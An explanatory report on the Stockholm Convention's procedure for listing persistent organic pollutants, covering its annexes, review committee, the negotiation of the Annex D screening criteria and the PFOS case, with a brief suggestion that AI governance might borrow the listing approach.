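# How the Stockholm Convention adds chemicals to its lists, and whether AI governance could copy the procedure

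## The treaty, its three lists and the expert committee

The Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants is a treaty against chemicals that stay in the environment for a long time, build up in animals and people, and reach places where nobody has used them. Governments adopted it in Stockholm on 22 May 2001, and it came into force on 17 May 2004. It began with twelve chemicals. To add another, a government proposes the chemical, a committee of experts reviews it, and a meeting of all the governments in the treaty decides.

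A persistent organic pollutant, or POP, is a carbon-based chemical that breaks down slowly, builds up in living things, travels far from its source and causes harm. Annex D of the treaty contains a test for each of these properties, some of them numerical. The combination matters more than any single property. A poison that decays within days does its damage near the field where it was sprayed, but winds, ocean currents and migrating animals can carry one that lasts for years much farther. If the poison also stays in the body, an animal gathers more of it over a lifetime, and a predator takes in what all its prey have stored, so levels rise along the food chain, a process called biomagnification.

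The treaty's preamble, published in full on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental agreements, singles out the Arctic because biomagnification puts its ecosystems and indigenous communities at particular risk and POPs in traditional foods are a public health problem there. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a service that covers environmental negotiations, reports in *21st Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2025) that very low exposures to POPs can lead to cancer, nerve damage, immune disease and reproductive disorders, and can interfere with the development of infants and children.

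One country cannot solve this problem alone. An Arctic government can ban a pesticide at home and still find it in local fish and seals, because the source may be farmland or a waste dump on another continent. The source country suffers only some of the harm but would pay most of the cost of stopping it.

The Governing Council of the UN Environment Programme launched negotiations in February 1997. The resulting treaty needed fifty ratifications to take effect. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin counted 186 parties in October 2025, and the United Nations Treaty Collection, the official register, gave the same number in March 2026. A party is a state or regional organisation that has agreed to be bound by the treaty, and the European Union is one. The United States signed the treaty but has never ratified it.

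### What the three annexes require

A chemical comes under the treaty's controls when the parties add it to one or more of three annexes. This is called listing, and the annex determines what the parties must do.

| Annex | Main duty of each party | Chemicals on the list in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| A (elimination) | End production, use, import and export | Aldrin, chlordane, dieldrin, endrin, heptachlor, hexachlorobenzene, mirex, toxaphene, polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) |
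| B (restriction) | Limit production and use to the purposes in the annex | DDT |
| C (unintentional production) | Reduce releases from human activity | Dioxins, furans, hexachlorobenzene, PCBs |

Eight of the original twelve chemicals are pesticides. PCBs and hexachlorobenzene were industrial chemicals, and they are listed in both Annex A and Annex C because they also form by accident.

Each entry in Annex A of the Stockholm Convention (2019) gives the chemical's name and registry number, a line for production, a line for use, and a column for exemptions, which let some countries continue a particular use for a limited time. The column reads "None" on both lines for alpha-hexachlorocyclohexane, a by-product of making the insecticide lindane, but still lists several uses for chlordane, including termite control in buildings and dams and as an additive in plywood glue. The convention also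 restricts trade, so a party may import a chemical in Annex A or B only to dispose of it safely or for a use that the annex still allows that party. Where an exemption is still in effect, a party may export the chemical to a country outside the treaty only if that country certifies each year how it will use the chemical and commits to minimising releases. These rules do not apply to small quantities for laboratory research.

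Annex B covers chemicals that governments want to restrict but are not ready to give up. The original example is DDT, which countries with malaria still spray against mosquitoes. The annex permits its production and use to control insects that carry disease.

Annex C works differently because dioxins and furans are unintended by-products of waste incinerators, metal works and similar processes, so a ban on production would not work. Each party must instead draw up an action plan within two years, estimate its releases from an inventory of sources, and review its strategy every five years. It must also require new plants in the most important source categories to use the best available techniques, at the latest four years after the treaty takes effect for that country. The stated goal is "continuing minimization and, where feasible, ultimate elimination".

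Listing also affects existing stocks of a chemical. When the last permitted use of a chemical in Annex A or B ends, the remaining stocks count as waste, except any that a party may still export. Parties must generally destroy the POP content of waste or transform it irreversibly, and they may not recycle waste in ways that recover the chemical. Because this costs money, developed countries undertook to provide funds so that developing countries could meet the "agreed full incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra costs the treaty causes them. Listing decisions therefore involve budgets as well as science, which probably explains much of the argument over individual chemicals.

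### Why the lists had to stay open

A treaty that names the substances it controls starts to go out of date as soon as governments sign it. Manufacturers introduce new substances and replace banned chemicals with closely related ones, and evidence against chemicals already in use may take decades to gather. Renegotiating the whole treaty would be slow, since the Stockholm Convention took more than seven years from the start of talks to entry into force. Amending the main text is hardly quicker. Under Article 21, the parties try for consensus and can fall back on a three-fourths vote. The amendment then takes effect only after three-fourths of the parties have ratified it, which would mean 140 ratifications at the present membership, and it binds only those that accepted it.

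The drafters kept the same adoption rule for the three lists but changed what happens after adoption. A new listing takes effect for most parties one year after the UN notifies them of it, without ratification, unless they decline to be bound. The drafters made the tests that a chemical must meet much harder to change than the lists. Amending Annex D, E or F, which govern the committee's reviews, requires consensus, and parties cannot vote if they fail to reach it.

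The treaty also has a weaker safeguard that does not depend on listing. A party that already assesses new pesticides or industrial chemicals must regulate with the aim of keeping new POPs off the market, using the Annex D criteria as a guide. For chemicals already in use, it only has to consider those criteria "where appropriate". Neither duty applies to countries that have no assessment scheme. Control of older chemicals in wide use, and of chemicals in countries with little regulatory capacity, therefore depends heavily on the international lists.

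An agreement on AI would face the same difficulty, because the models and capabilities it covered would keep changing after governments signed it. If its text named particular systems or set a specific threshold, the parties would need a way to revise them without renegotiating the whole agreement.

### Nomination, review and decision

Only a party can nominate a chemical. A scientist, a company or a campaign group that wants one listed has to persuade a government to put it forward. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee*, a preview of the committee's September 2026 session, describes two recent nominations. Norway proposed decabromodiphenylethane and its related substances, and the European Union proposed bis(2-ethylhexyl) tetrabromophthalate. Both are flame retardants widely used in plastics.

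The secretariat, which the UN Environment Programme runs, checks only that a proposal contains the required information. The proposal then goes to the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee (POPRC), which screens the chemical, assesses the risk it poses, examines possible controls and makes a recommendation. Only the Conference of the Parties (COP), the meeting of all the parties, can list a chemical. Each party has one vote. The European Union can vote in place of its member states, with one vote for each that is a party, but the Union and its members cannot both vote. Article 8 obliges the COP to take "due account" of the committee's recommendation, including any scientific uncertainty, and to decide "in a precautionary manner".

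The COP has so far followed the committee's advice on whether to list a chemical. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, by October 2025 the COP had listed all 22 POPs that the committee had recommended. This figure somewhat overstates the procedure's success because it excludes proposals that the committee had set aside or was still debating. The COP departs from the committee's advice more often on the terms of a listing. In 2025 it placed three recommended chemicals in Annex A but attached exemptions beyond those the committee had proposed, and it added a new exemption for UV-328, a plastics additive already on the list.

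The committee discussed this when it met that autumn. Its chair, Peter Dawson of New Zealand, said the parties were entitled to ask for more exemptions. Lamin Jaiteh, the member from The Gambia, said the committee works from a scientific perspective, while political considerations enter at the COP. The International Pollutants Elimination Network, a campaign group, complained that governments had added exemptions "just in case", and an observer from South Africa said it looked as though the committee's work had been undone. But Joswa Aoudou of Cameroon welcomed the COP's flexibility, because he thought the committee had passed over some requests that were supported by evidence. The experts thus have more authority over whether a chemical belongs on a list than over how strictly the listing applies.

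The COP normally meets every two years, together with the conferences of two sister treaties, the Basel Convention on hazardous waste and the Rotterdam Convention on trade in hazardous chemicals. Down To Earth's *Global chemical review committee adopts guidance on insecticide methyl parathion* (2026) reports that the next Rotterdam conference is scheduled for 19 to 30 April 2027 in Panama City. If the usual practice holds, the Stockholm parties will meet in the same fortnight.

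### Who sits on the committee

The COP created the committee at its first meeting, in Punta del Este, Uruguay, in May 2005. The committee has 31 members, who are experts in assessing or managing chemicals. Governments nominate them and the COP appoints them, aiming for a fair spread across the five regional groups of the United Nations. In 2025, eight members came from Africa, eight from Asia and the Pacific, seven from Western Europe and allied countries such as Canada and New Zealand, five from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe. China, India, Japan and Germany each had an expert on the committee that year, but Russia did not.

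Terms last about four years, and the COP fills the seats in batches. At its tenth meeting it appointed 17 experts to serve from the close of that meeting, in June 2022, until 4 May 2026, according to the decision on InforMEA. Staggering the terms preserves some continuity, but turnover is considerable. Dawson welcomed 11 new experts at the 2025 session. The committee has met every year since its creation, usually for a week and in recent years in Rome. Between sessions, smaller working groups draft the reports and collect comments.

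Committee members must make every effort to agree by consensus. If that fails, a recommendation can pass with the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting, or 21 votes if all 31 take part.

Because governments choose the experts, the rules on private interests matter somewhat. Every member signs a declaration of interest before taking part in the committee's work, according to the Stockholm Convention's *POPRC Members* page. The declaration form requires experts to disclose anything that could amount to a "real, potential or apparent conflict of interest", and outside specialists whom the committee invites must do the same. The committee can draw these specialists from a roster to which the parties nominate people with knowledge of particular substances. The rules can reveal a consultancy or a shareholding, but they are less suited to the more common worry that experts might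 follow the line of the government that nominated them, since governments nominate every member.

Observers far outnumber the committee's members. The 2025 session drew 30 members and 109 observers from 56 governments and organisations. Some observers came from countries with no seat on the committee, such as Russia and South Africa, while China and Japan had both a member and observers. Trade associations represented carmakers, aerospace firms, plastics producers and drug companies. The International Pollutants Elimination Network and Alaska Community Action on Toxics, which campaign against toxic chemicals, also attended.

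Observers have no vote, but they comment on draft reports and often hold information that the committee cannot get elsewhere. When the committee considered an exemption for a chemical used to make inhalers, the pharmaceutical association supplied figures of about 15 tons a year for the intermediate product and less than six grams for the estimated release of the listed substance. The treaty helps a little by not allowing information on health and environmental safety to count as confidential, but it cannot make companies take part. Timo Seppälä, the Finnish member, observed in 2025 that several industries took no part in the committee's work and that some sectors, such as defence, had not supplied information. Some governments then asked the COP for exemptions that the experts had never examined.

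The United States also attends as an observer. Because it is outside the treaty, it cannot nominate a chemical or vote at the COP, but it can take part in the debate. In 2025 its representative told the committee that the evidence on brominated dioxins was sufficient for the molecules with four or more halogen atoms, and suggested limiting the proposal to those.

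## Writing the screening criteria, 1995 to 2001

Governments chose the first twelve chemicals before they had agreed on how to recognise a POP. In March 1995 the Governing Council of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) invited several international chemical safety bodies to assess a list of twelve substances. In June 1996 experts meeting in Manila concluded that the evidence justified a binding global treaty on them. When the Governing Council launched the negotiations in February 1997, it asked the negotiators to set up a group to develop "science-based criteria" for adding other chemicals.

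The negotiators created this Criteria Expert Group at their first session, in Montreal in mid-1998. Its mandate covered persistence, bioaccumulation, toxicity and exposure in different regions. The group also had to consider transport by air, water and migrating animals, and the possible influence of tropical climates. It met in Bangkok in October 1998 and in Vienna in June 1999. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 26–30 October 1998* (1998), the Thai hosts expected 40 to 60 experts, but more than 100 delegates arrived. Iceland's delegate told the meeting that the criteria would determine whether the treaty stayed limited to twelve chemicals or could cover others.

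### The regional precedent

The group had a model in the Aarhus Protocol on POPs, which 32 countries and the European Community signed on 24 June 1998, five days before the Montreal session opened. The protocol belongs to a European and North American air pollution treaty. It covered 16 substances, and the related Decision 1998/2 contained tests for adding more. A government that proposed a substance had to submit a risk profile showing that it was toxic, persistent and bioaccumulative and that it travelled long distances through the air.

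The regional test for transport required a half-life in air of more than two days and a vapour pressure below 1,000 pascals, about a hundredth of normal air pressure. Vapour pressure measures how readily a substance evaporates, and a very volatile substance tends to stay in the air instead of settling on land or water. Monitoring data from remote regions could replace both requirements.

In Bangkok, France proposed Decision 1998/2 as the starting point, and Canada agreed that its values were useful. Others wanted to treat them only as a guide. Cameroon pointed out that the values came from a regional agreement, and Finland objected that they covered only transport through air, while the group's mandate also covered water and migrating animals. France itself did not want to exclude substances merely because their volatility exceeded the regional limit. The Stockholm Convention kept the decision's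 two-day half-life but has no limit on vapour pressure.

Part of the test for persistence is older still. According to *Considerations of temperature in the context of the persistence classification*, Canada and the United States defined a persistent toxic substance in their 1978 Great Lakes agreement as one with a half-life in water of more than eight weeks. Several delegations wanted almost the same threshold, two months, for the global treaty.

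### The disputed numbers

By the end of the Bangkok session, the group had agreed on four criteria and on several, but not all, of the cut-offs. UNEP's *Draft proposal on procedures for identifying persistent organic pollutants* (1999), the text that went to Vienna, gives rival figures in square brackets, which usually mark disagreement between governments in treaty drafts.

One dispute concerned half-life in water. The Vienna meeting defined half-life as the time a chemical takes to break down to half its original concentration, so that a chemical that had only moved from the water into the sediment would not count as gone. Everyone accepted a cut-off of six months for soil and sediment. A quarter of a chemical with that half-life remains after a year.

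For water, the European Union, Senegal and Greenpeace wanted a half-life threshold of two months, while the United States and Japan wanted six. After a year, 1.6% of a chemical with a two-month half-life remains, compared with 25% of one with a six-month half-life, so the lower threshold would bring in chemicals that disappear much faster. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 14–18 June 1999* (1999) gives the arguments on each side. Senegal said that water posed greater risks of exposure than soil, and Greenpeace said that chemicals move more easily in water. Japan wanted the same figure for water, soil and sediment. The United States said that the available test methods could not reliably distinguish a half-life of two months from one of six.

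The delegates had less trouble with the main measure of bioaccumulation, the bioconcentration factor (BCF). This is the concentration of a chemical in an aquatic organism divided by its concentration in the surrounding water. Suppose a lake contains 0.002 micrograms of a chemical per litre and its fish contain 12 micrograms per kilogram. The BCF is 12 divided by 0.002, or 6,000, above the agreed cut-off of 5,000. If the fish contained 8 micrograms per kilogram, the BCF would be 4,000, below the cut-off.

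Measuring a BCF takes time and live animals. *Bioaccumulation in aquatic systems* describes the standard laboratory test, in which fish usually spend 28 days in water containing the chemical, then go through a second phase without exposure. The group chose log Kow as a substitute for chemicals that nobody had tested this way.

Log Kow describes how a chemical divides between water and octanol, an oily alcohol that behaves somewhat like animal fat. It is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the chemical's concentration in octanol to its concentration in water. A log Kow of 5 means the chemical is 100,000 times more concentrated in the octanol than in the water, and a log Kow of 4 means 10,000 times.

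Denmark and Cuba wanted a log Kow cut-off of 4. Japan and Indonesia wanted 5, although Japan had suggested 4 in Bangkok eight months earlier. If fat makes up 5% of a fish's weight, and the chemical enters that fat as readily as it enters octanol, a log Kow of 5 implies a bioconcentration factor (BCF) of roughly 0.05 × 100,000, or 5,000. A log Kow of 4 implies only about 500. A cut-off of 5 therefore matches the BCF threshold, while a cut-off of 4 would catch many chemicals whose BCFs are below that threshold. Denmark called 4 a precautionary value and wanted to give companies an incentive to obtain a proper BCF. The lower cut-off would presumably have done so, because the maker of a chemical with a log Kow between 4 and 5 could show that its BCF was below the threshold only by paying for the fish test.

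The longest argument was about harm. The United States wanted the proposing government to compare a chemical's toxicity with the levels that long-range transport produced in distant places. Australia also wanted information on exposure at the screening stage. Finland, Norway and Germany did not want to make evidence of exposure mandatory so early. The Gambia warned that many countries would struggle to supply the toxicity comparisons even with assistance. Sweden opposed requiring any toxicity data, arguing that accumulation after long-range transport was reason enough for concern.

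The delegates also failed to define "long-range". Sweden suggested defining it as more than a hundred kilometres from the source, but Russia objected to any fixed distance because countries and climates differ so much. Australia wanted the treaty to deal only with problems that regional agreements could not handle.

Reiner Arndt of Germany, the group's co-chair, closed the Vienna meeting by saying that only political negotiation could remove the remaining brackets. *POPs Negotiations Slow*, a bulletin from the campaign group Pesticide Action Network North America (PANNA), reported that disagreements over the criteria continued after the September 1999 negotiating session. The governments finished the text in Johannesburg in December 2000, and each camp got part of what it wanted. The cut-off for half-life in water is two months, as the Europeans had asked, and the cut-off for log Kow is 5,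 as Japan and Indonesia had asked. The proposing government must compare toxicity data with the chemical's levels far from its source only "where possible", and this comparison is not one of the criteria. The treaty sets no minimum distance for long-range transport.

Science does not explain all of these positions. In the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's view, delegations also wanted numbers that fit their domestic or regional rules. *The origin and evolution of assessment criteria for persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic chemicals* (Matthies, Solomon and colleagues, 2016) likewise concludes that such criteria "are not defined purely by science". That conclusion carries some weight because Andrew Gilman of Canada, who co-wrote the paper, had co-chaired the working group on the criteria at both sessions.

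### How far the original twelve shaped the tests

The experts seem to have based the criteria partly on the twelve chemicals, which had been chosen first. Germany told the Bangkok meeting that the properties of the twelve were an important starting point, along with Decision 1998/2. Rodan, Pennington and colleagues (1999) also described the negotiators as guided by the initial list. But the two-month figure for water came from the Great Lakes agreement, and other cut-offs resulted from bargaining.

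Rodan and colleagues used theory, measured data and models of how chemicals spread between air, water and soil to examine whether the cut-offs in the European and North American agreements were sensible. They found the cut-offs reasonable because they tended to separate a small group of clearly hazardous POPs from the great majority of organic chemicals, while still allowing governments to respond to risks that nobody had yet identified.

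The first half of that finding is easier to accept than the second. Researchers can check whether a cut-off separates DDT from ordinary solvents, but not whether it works for a type of pollutant they have not thought of. Matthies and colleagues noted that the reference chemicals behind such criteria were neutral (without electric charge) and hydrophobic (not readily mixing with water). Much of the data also came from laboratory tests. The cut-offs were therefore most reliable for chemicals similar to those already on the list.

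### What Annex D requires

Annex D of the Stockholm Convention requires the proposing government to identify the chemical, including its structure, and to provide information on four criteria. The annex gives alternatives to most of its numerical thresholds.

| Criterion | Numerical test | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Half-life above two months in water, or above six months in soil, or above six months in sediment | Evidence that the chemical is otherwise persistent enough to justify considering it |
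| Bioaccumulation | BCF or bioaccumulation factor above 5,000 in aquatic species; without such data, log Kow above 5 | Other reasons for concern, such as high bioaccumulation in other species or high toxicity; or monitoring data from living things that indicate enough potential to accumulate |
| Long-range environmental transport | Half-life in air above two days, where the case rests on the chemical's properties or on models and it travels significantly by air | Levels of potential concern measured far from the source; or monitoring data showing that transport by air, water or migratory species may have occurred; or properties or models showing potential for transport by water or migratory species |
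| Adverse effects | None | Evidence of harm to human health or the environment; or toxicity data that indicate the potential for damage |

The bioaccumulation factor in the second row is like the BCF, but it also includes what an animal takes in with its food. The proposing government must also state its reasons for concern and briefly explain why the chemical needs global control. It should provide further information if it can, and it may use technical expertise from any source.

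A chemical with a two-day half-life in air can cross a continent in meaningful amounts. A steady wind of 5 metres per second would carry it 864 kilometres in two days, with half of it still intact, and 4,320 kilometres in ten days, with about 3% left. A chemical with a half-life of six hours would travel only 108 kilometres before half of it had broken down. These distances are only illustrations, because real winds change direction, and rain and snow bring chemicals down to the ground.

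A chemical must meet all four criteria, but it can meet each one by satisfying any one of the options listed under it. A persistent and toxic chemical that does not accumulate in living things should therefore fail, however far it travels. Colombia raised this problem in Vienna, and Denmark suggested addressing it through the clause on other reasons for concern, where high toxicity could make up for a lower bioconcentration factor. The final text includes such a clause.

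As a result, a chemical that misses a number in Annex D can usually still meet the criterion. A BCF of 6,000 is enough to meet the criterion for bioaccumulation, but if the BCF is 3,000, the committee can still consider the alternatives. The half-life in air is a partial exception because it limits what a government can prove from models and chemical properties alone, though measurements from a remote place can be used instead.

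The criteria for transport and harm are the hardest to apply mechanically. The *Pesticide Registration Toolkit*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), includes an online tool that helps regulators identify highly hazardous pesticides. The tool includes the tests for persistence and bioaccumulation but leaves transport and harm for regulators to assess, because those criteria are "to some extent subjective". The committee's later disputes have often been about transport and toxicity.

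### PFOS and the fish test

Perfluorooctane sulfonate (PFOS) was an early test of the alternatives. Manufacturers used it and related chemicals in stain-resistant coatings and firefighting foams. Sweden nominated PFOS in 2005, and the committee considered it at its first meeting that November.

Most of the original POPs dissolve in fat and accumulate there. PFOS has a chain of carbon and fluorine atoms that repels both oil and water, with an electrically charged group at the other end. The Danish EPA's *More environmentally friendly alternatives to PFOS-compounds and PFOA* explains that these properties keep chemicals of this type from accumulating in fatty tissue. PFOS instead binds to proteins in the liver and blood.

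This undermined both numerical tests for bioaccumulation. Log Kow assumes that chemicals build up in fat, and chemists could not measure it directly for PFOS, because PFOS forms a third layer when mixed with octanol and water. The fish tests worked but gave low results. The Government of Canada's *Ecological screening assessment report on perfluorooctane sulfonate, salts and precursors* lists BCFs of 690 to 2,796 for whole fish, well below the required 5,000.

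The evidence from wild animals was very different. The same assessment gives bioaccumulation factors of 6,300 to 125,000 for Canadian wildlife. It also reports that PFOS levels in polar bear livers were higher than any concentration of PCBs, chlordane or similar chemicals previously found in polar bear fat. These bears live far from any factory that made PFOS, so the measurements were also evidence of long-range transport.

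Although PFOS had low bioconcentration factors, the committee accepted that it met the bioaccumulation criterion because levels in predators were high. The Conference of the Parties listed PFOS in Annex B in May 2009.

Several things probably explain the difference between the laboratory and Arctic figures. The test exposes fish to a chemical through water for about a month, while a polar bear eats contaminated seals for years, and PFOS leaves the body slowly. Fish can also release a fairly water-soluble chemical through their gills, which a bear cannot do. Some of the difference comes from what the scientists measured, because the laboratory BCFs are for whole fish, while the field values are for particular tissues, and PFOS concentrates in the liver.

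A chemical can meet the numerical test in Annex D with either a BCF or a bioaccumulation factor above 5,000 in aquatic species, but the annex has no rule for which should prevail if they conflict. Someone who trusted the field values for aquatic animals could therefore argue that PFOS had passed the test after all. The evidence from polar bears made it unnecessary to settle that question.

The evidence that these levels were harmful depended on further judgement. In a laboratory study, the lowest liver concentration at which animals showed effects was 40.8 micrograms per gram. The Government of Canada divided this by 100 as a safety margin, which gave a limit of 0.408. The highest level in a polar bear from southern Hudson Bay was 3.77 micrograms per gram, or 9.2 times that limit. Calculations from other toxic effects gave ratios between 2.1 and 19. Without the safety margin, the bear's level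 was less than a tenth of the concentration that had caused effects in the laboratory. Scientists commonly use such a margin when they apply results from one species to another, but they have to choose its size, and here whether the bear's level is above or below the limit depends on that choice.

### How much flexibility is too much?

Article 8 of the treaty requires the committee to apply the criteria in a "flexible and transparent way" and to weigh all the information in an "integrative and balanced manner". Similar wording was already in the draft for Vienna, where Japan tried to remove it. Under one understanding of "flexible", reported by Iceland's delegate, a chemical that narrowly missed one criterion could still pass if it comfortably met two or more of the others. The final text neither adopts nor rules out this reading. It goes further than the alternatives in Annex D, which let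 a government prove persistence in a different way but do not let high toxicity make up for a lack of persistence.

PFOS is good evidence that the criteria should allow alternatives to the bioconcentration factor (BCF), which is measured in fish to predict whether a chemical will build up in animals. Once scientists have found the chemical in polar bears at record levels, that observation matters much more than the prediction. A committee that had to follow the BCF alone would have rejected PFOS, because it did not behave like the older chemicals for which the test worked best.

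Matthies (2016) notes in *Supporting Information for Matthies et al. 2016* that pass-or-fail tests are difficult to apply when a chemical has several measured values, particularly if they lie close to the limit. This is a constant problem with half-lives. Finland reminded the Bangkok meeting that chemicals break down more slowly in cold water, and Ethiopia questioned in Vienna whether data from temperate countries were valid in the tropics. Annex D sets no temperature for the tests, so the same chemical might pass in one laboratory and fail in another.

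Many chemicals may have no measurements to compare with the criteria. Germany surveyed about 2,000 chemicals before the Vienna meeting and found enough data for simple screening but very little on half-lives in water and air. If measurements were the only way to meet the criteria, a company could protect a product by not testing it.

The main argument against flexibility is that it makes decisions hard to predict. A manufacturer can measure a BCF and compare it with 5,000, but it cannot know what a committee will regard as "other reasons for concern". If a BCF of 2,796 can be enough with evidence from predators, Annex D does not specify whether 1,000 would be, or how strong the other evidence would then have to be. Two similar chemicals could get different results because different experts were on the committee. Wide discretion also gives national interests more room to influence a decision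 that is supposed to be scientific.

These objections are serious but not decisive at this stage, because a chemical that passes the screening goes on to a full review and is not yet subject to any controls. Passing a harmless chemical takes up the committee's time and worries the manufacturer, while rejecting a real POP allows more of it to build up in places from which nobody can remove it. Lenient screening therefore makes sense, provided that the later stages are stricter and the committee explains which evidence it relied on.

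Flexibility helps less with new chemicals. Scientists could overrule the fish tests for PFOS because it had already spread to polar bears in the Arctic. A recently introduced chemical with a similar structure would have no such data, only a low BCF and perhaps a log Kow that meant little. Greenpeace raised a similar problem in Bangkok when it warned that monitoring would reveal little about new products that companies were still making in small quantities.

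## From nomination to recommendation

A chemical that passes the screening can be controlled only after two reports and a vote of governments. Article 8 sets out the whole procedure in nine paragraphs, which the Centre for International Law's *2001 Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2001) reproduces in full. The committee must settle three legal questions in a fixed order: whether the chemical meets the screening criteria, whether the harm it is likely to do far from its source warrants global action, and which controls the evidence justifies.

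The committee can answer yes to one question and still fail to agree on the next. In October 2025, it agreed that a group of brominated dioxins and furans met all the criteria but could not agree on whether they warranted global controls, according to the BRS Conventions' *Experts defer decision on new dioxins* (2025), an announcement from the secretariat shared by the Stockholm treaty and its two sister treaties.

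The table follows the five steps in the secretariat's own outline, the Stockholm Convention's *Overview and Mandate*.

| Step and who acts | Question | Evidence | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal (a party submits it, the secretariat checks it) | Does it contain the information in Annex D? | The proposal | It goes to the committee | Article 8 has no rule |
| Screening (committee) | Does the chemical meet the criteria? | The proposal, judged against Annex D | The committee calls for Annex E information | The committee sets the proposal aside |
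| Risk profile (committee) | Does the likely harm from long-range transport warrant global action? | Annex E information and comments on a draft | The committee calls for Annex F information | The committee sets the proposal aside |
| Risk management evaluation (committee) | Which controls are justified, and should the COP consider listing? | Annex F information and the risk profile | The committee recommends listing | Article 8 has no set-aside rule |
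| Decision (COP) | Should the chemical go on a list, and with what controls? | The committee's recommendation | The COP amends Annex A, B or C | The chemical stays off the lists |

### The proposal

A government can draft its proposal with help from other parties or from the secretariat. Because the secretariat checks only for completeness, a weak proposal still reaches the committee if every item is filled in. The secretariat has no authority to forward an incomplete proposal, so the government presumably has to supply what is missing.

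The committee's terms of reference, in the Stockholm Convention's *Establishment of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee*, also allow the nominating government to attach a draft risk profile and a draft risk management evaluation. This saves the committee work, but it also lets a government that wants the chemical listed write the first version of the case. The terms limit this advantage a little by directing the committee's drafters to rely first on existing peer-reviewed material.

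### The risk profile

After a chemical passes screening, the committee publishes its evaluation and invites all parties and observers to send the information described in Annex E. Governments, manufacturers and campaign groups can all respond. The committee then drafts a risk profile, collects technical comments and completes the profile.

Annex E covers how much of the chemical is produced, how it is used and released, and its toxic effects, including those that arise when several chemicals act together. It also covers how the chemical moves and breaks down, what monitoring has found, and how much of it people and wildlife encounter, particularly after long-range transport. The last items are existing national assessments and the chemical's status under other treaties.

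The risk profile needs most of this information only "as far as possible", but it must include a bioconcentration or bioaccumulation factor based on measured values, unless monitoring data can serve instead. A new chemical with a log Kow of 6 that nobody has tested on fish would meet the numerical test for bioaccumulation at screening. For the risk profile, someone would have to run the fish test or find the chemical in wild animals. This stricter requirement at the later stage helps to justify lenient screening.

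The legal test is also stricter than at screening. The chemical must be "likely as a result of its long-range environmental transport" to cause significant harm to health or the environment, "such that global action is warranted". At screening, a government can show separately that a chemical may travel and that it may be toxic. The risk profile has to show that the amounts reaching distant places are likely to cause harm there. A pesticide that poisons only the workers who spray it would fail the test, however severe the poisoning, because the harm does not come from long-range transport and national law can deal with it.

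The treaty does not define "likely" or "significant", and it sets no ratio between the levels found in remote animals and those that cause harm in the laboratory. Two experts who accept the same measurements can therefore reach different answers. The result of Canada's comparison for PFOS in polar bears, for example, depended on the safety margin.

### Where the precaution clause applies

The sentence "Lack of full scientific certainty shall not prevent the proposal from proceeding" appears in Article 8, paragraph 7(a), which covers the committee's decision on the risk profile. The provisions on screening and on the committee's final recommendation have no equivalent, although those on screening call for flexibility. Paragraph 9 separately requires the COP to decide "in a precautionary manner."

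The clause's effect depends on how broadly one reads it. On a narrow reading, it applies once the committee considers significant harm likely, and it prevents members from holding the proposal back until they have proof. On a broader reading, doubt should count in favour of proceeding even when the committee cannot say whether harm is likely.

The position of the clause favours the narrow reading, because paragraph 7(a) concerns chemicals that the committee has already judged likely to cause harm. The treaty's preamble, which describes precaution as "embedded within this Convention", and Article 1, which refers to the precautionary approach, support the broader reading. On the narrow reading, the clause requires the committee to tolerate a lack of certainty, but not a failure to show that harm is likely. This distinction is hard to enforce in a real dispute, because a sceptical member can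 present the same gap in the data as either one.

### The risk management evaluation

If the committee decides that the chemical warrants global action, it invites further information under Annex F. The risk management evaluation that follows must analyse possible controls, and the annex calls for the "full range of options, including management and elimination".

The committee considers whether each control is technically feasible, how well it would reduce the risk and what it would cost. It also considers whether alternative products and processes work, what risks they carry and whether people can obtain them. Other considerations in Annex F include the effects on health, farming, biodiversity and the economy, the disposal of old stocks, countries' capacity to monitor the chemical, and the measures some countries have already taken.

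The annex includes environmental and health costs, so the evaluation can cover the damage from continued use as well as the expense of a ban. It also requires the evaluation to consider the parties' different circumstances. A substitute sold across Europe may be unavailable in a poorer country or too expensive for farmers there. But the annex gives no formula for weighing these points, and its list of considerations is only "indicative". It has no minimum data requirement comparable to the measured bioaccumulation value in Annex E.

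The committee then uses both reports to recommend whether the COP should consider listing the chemical, and in which annex. Its terms of reference require it to give reasons and record any dissenting views. The committee could presumably recommend against listing if no control seemed workable. Article 8 has no procedure for setting a proposal aside at this stage, perhaps because the COP makes the final decision.

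### Why costs come last

Annexes D and E do not cover the cost of controls or the availability of alternatives. The risk profile describes a chemical's uses under the heading of sources, because they help explain how it enters the environment. A manufacturer who argues at this stage that airlines cannot do without the chemical is raising a point that the committee considers later.

Assessing harm before cost keeps cost from obscuring the finding about harm. If experts weighed the two together and advised against listing, governments could not tell whether the chemical was safe or just too useful to restrict, or what to reconsider when a cheaper substitute appeared. With separate reports, the finding that a chemical causes harm stands even if the COP grants generous exemptions. The restricted listing of DDT shows that a chemical can be recognised as harmful and still be allowed for some uses,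 although DDT was on the original list and never went through this review. Assessing harm first also means that companies and governments do not have to compile cost data on chemicals that fail earlier.

Costs can still influence the committee's judgement of risk. A nominating government can attach a draft risk management evaluation, which gives the committee cost information at the start. The same 31 people answer all three questions, and the phrase "global action is warranted" is vague enough that a member worried about costs could vote no without mentioning them.

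Leaving costs until last also has a drawback. Firms that use small amounts of a chemical may not notice the review until it is nearly over, so the committee has little information on what they need. The agenda in the Stockholm Convention's *Twenty-second meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee (POPRC.22)* (2026) included ways to obtain more Annex F information. Poor information at this stage probably contributes to the late requests for exemptions that some committee members complained about in 2025. This is a reason to start collecting cost data earlier, but not to let it influence the risk profile.

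### Challenging a refusal

The committee can stop a proposal after the screening or after the risk profile, and governments can challenge either refusal.

When a proposal fails at screening, any party may resubmit it, including one that had no part in the original. The resubmission can explain why the committee should reconsider the proposal. If the committee sets it aside again, the party can bring the matter to the next COP, which may decide that the proposal should proceed. The COP must base this decision on the Annex D criteria and consider the committee's evaluation and any new information. If the proposal proceeds, the committee must prepare a risk profile.

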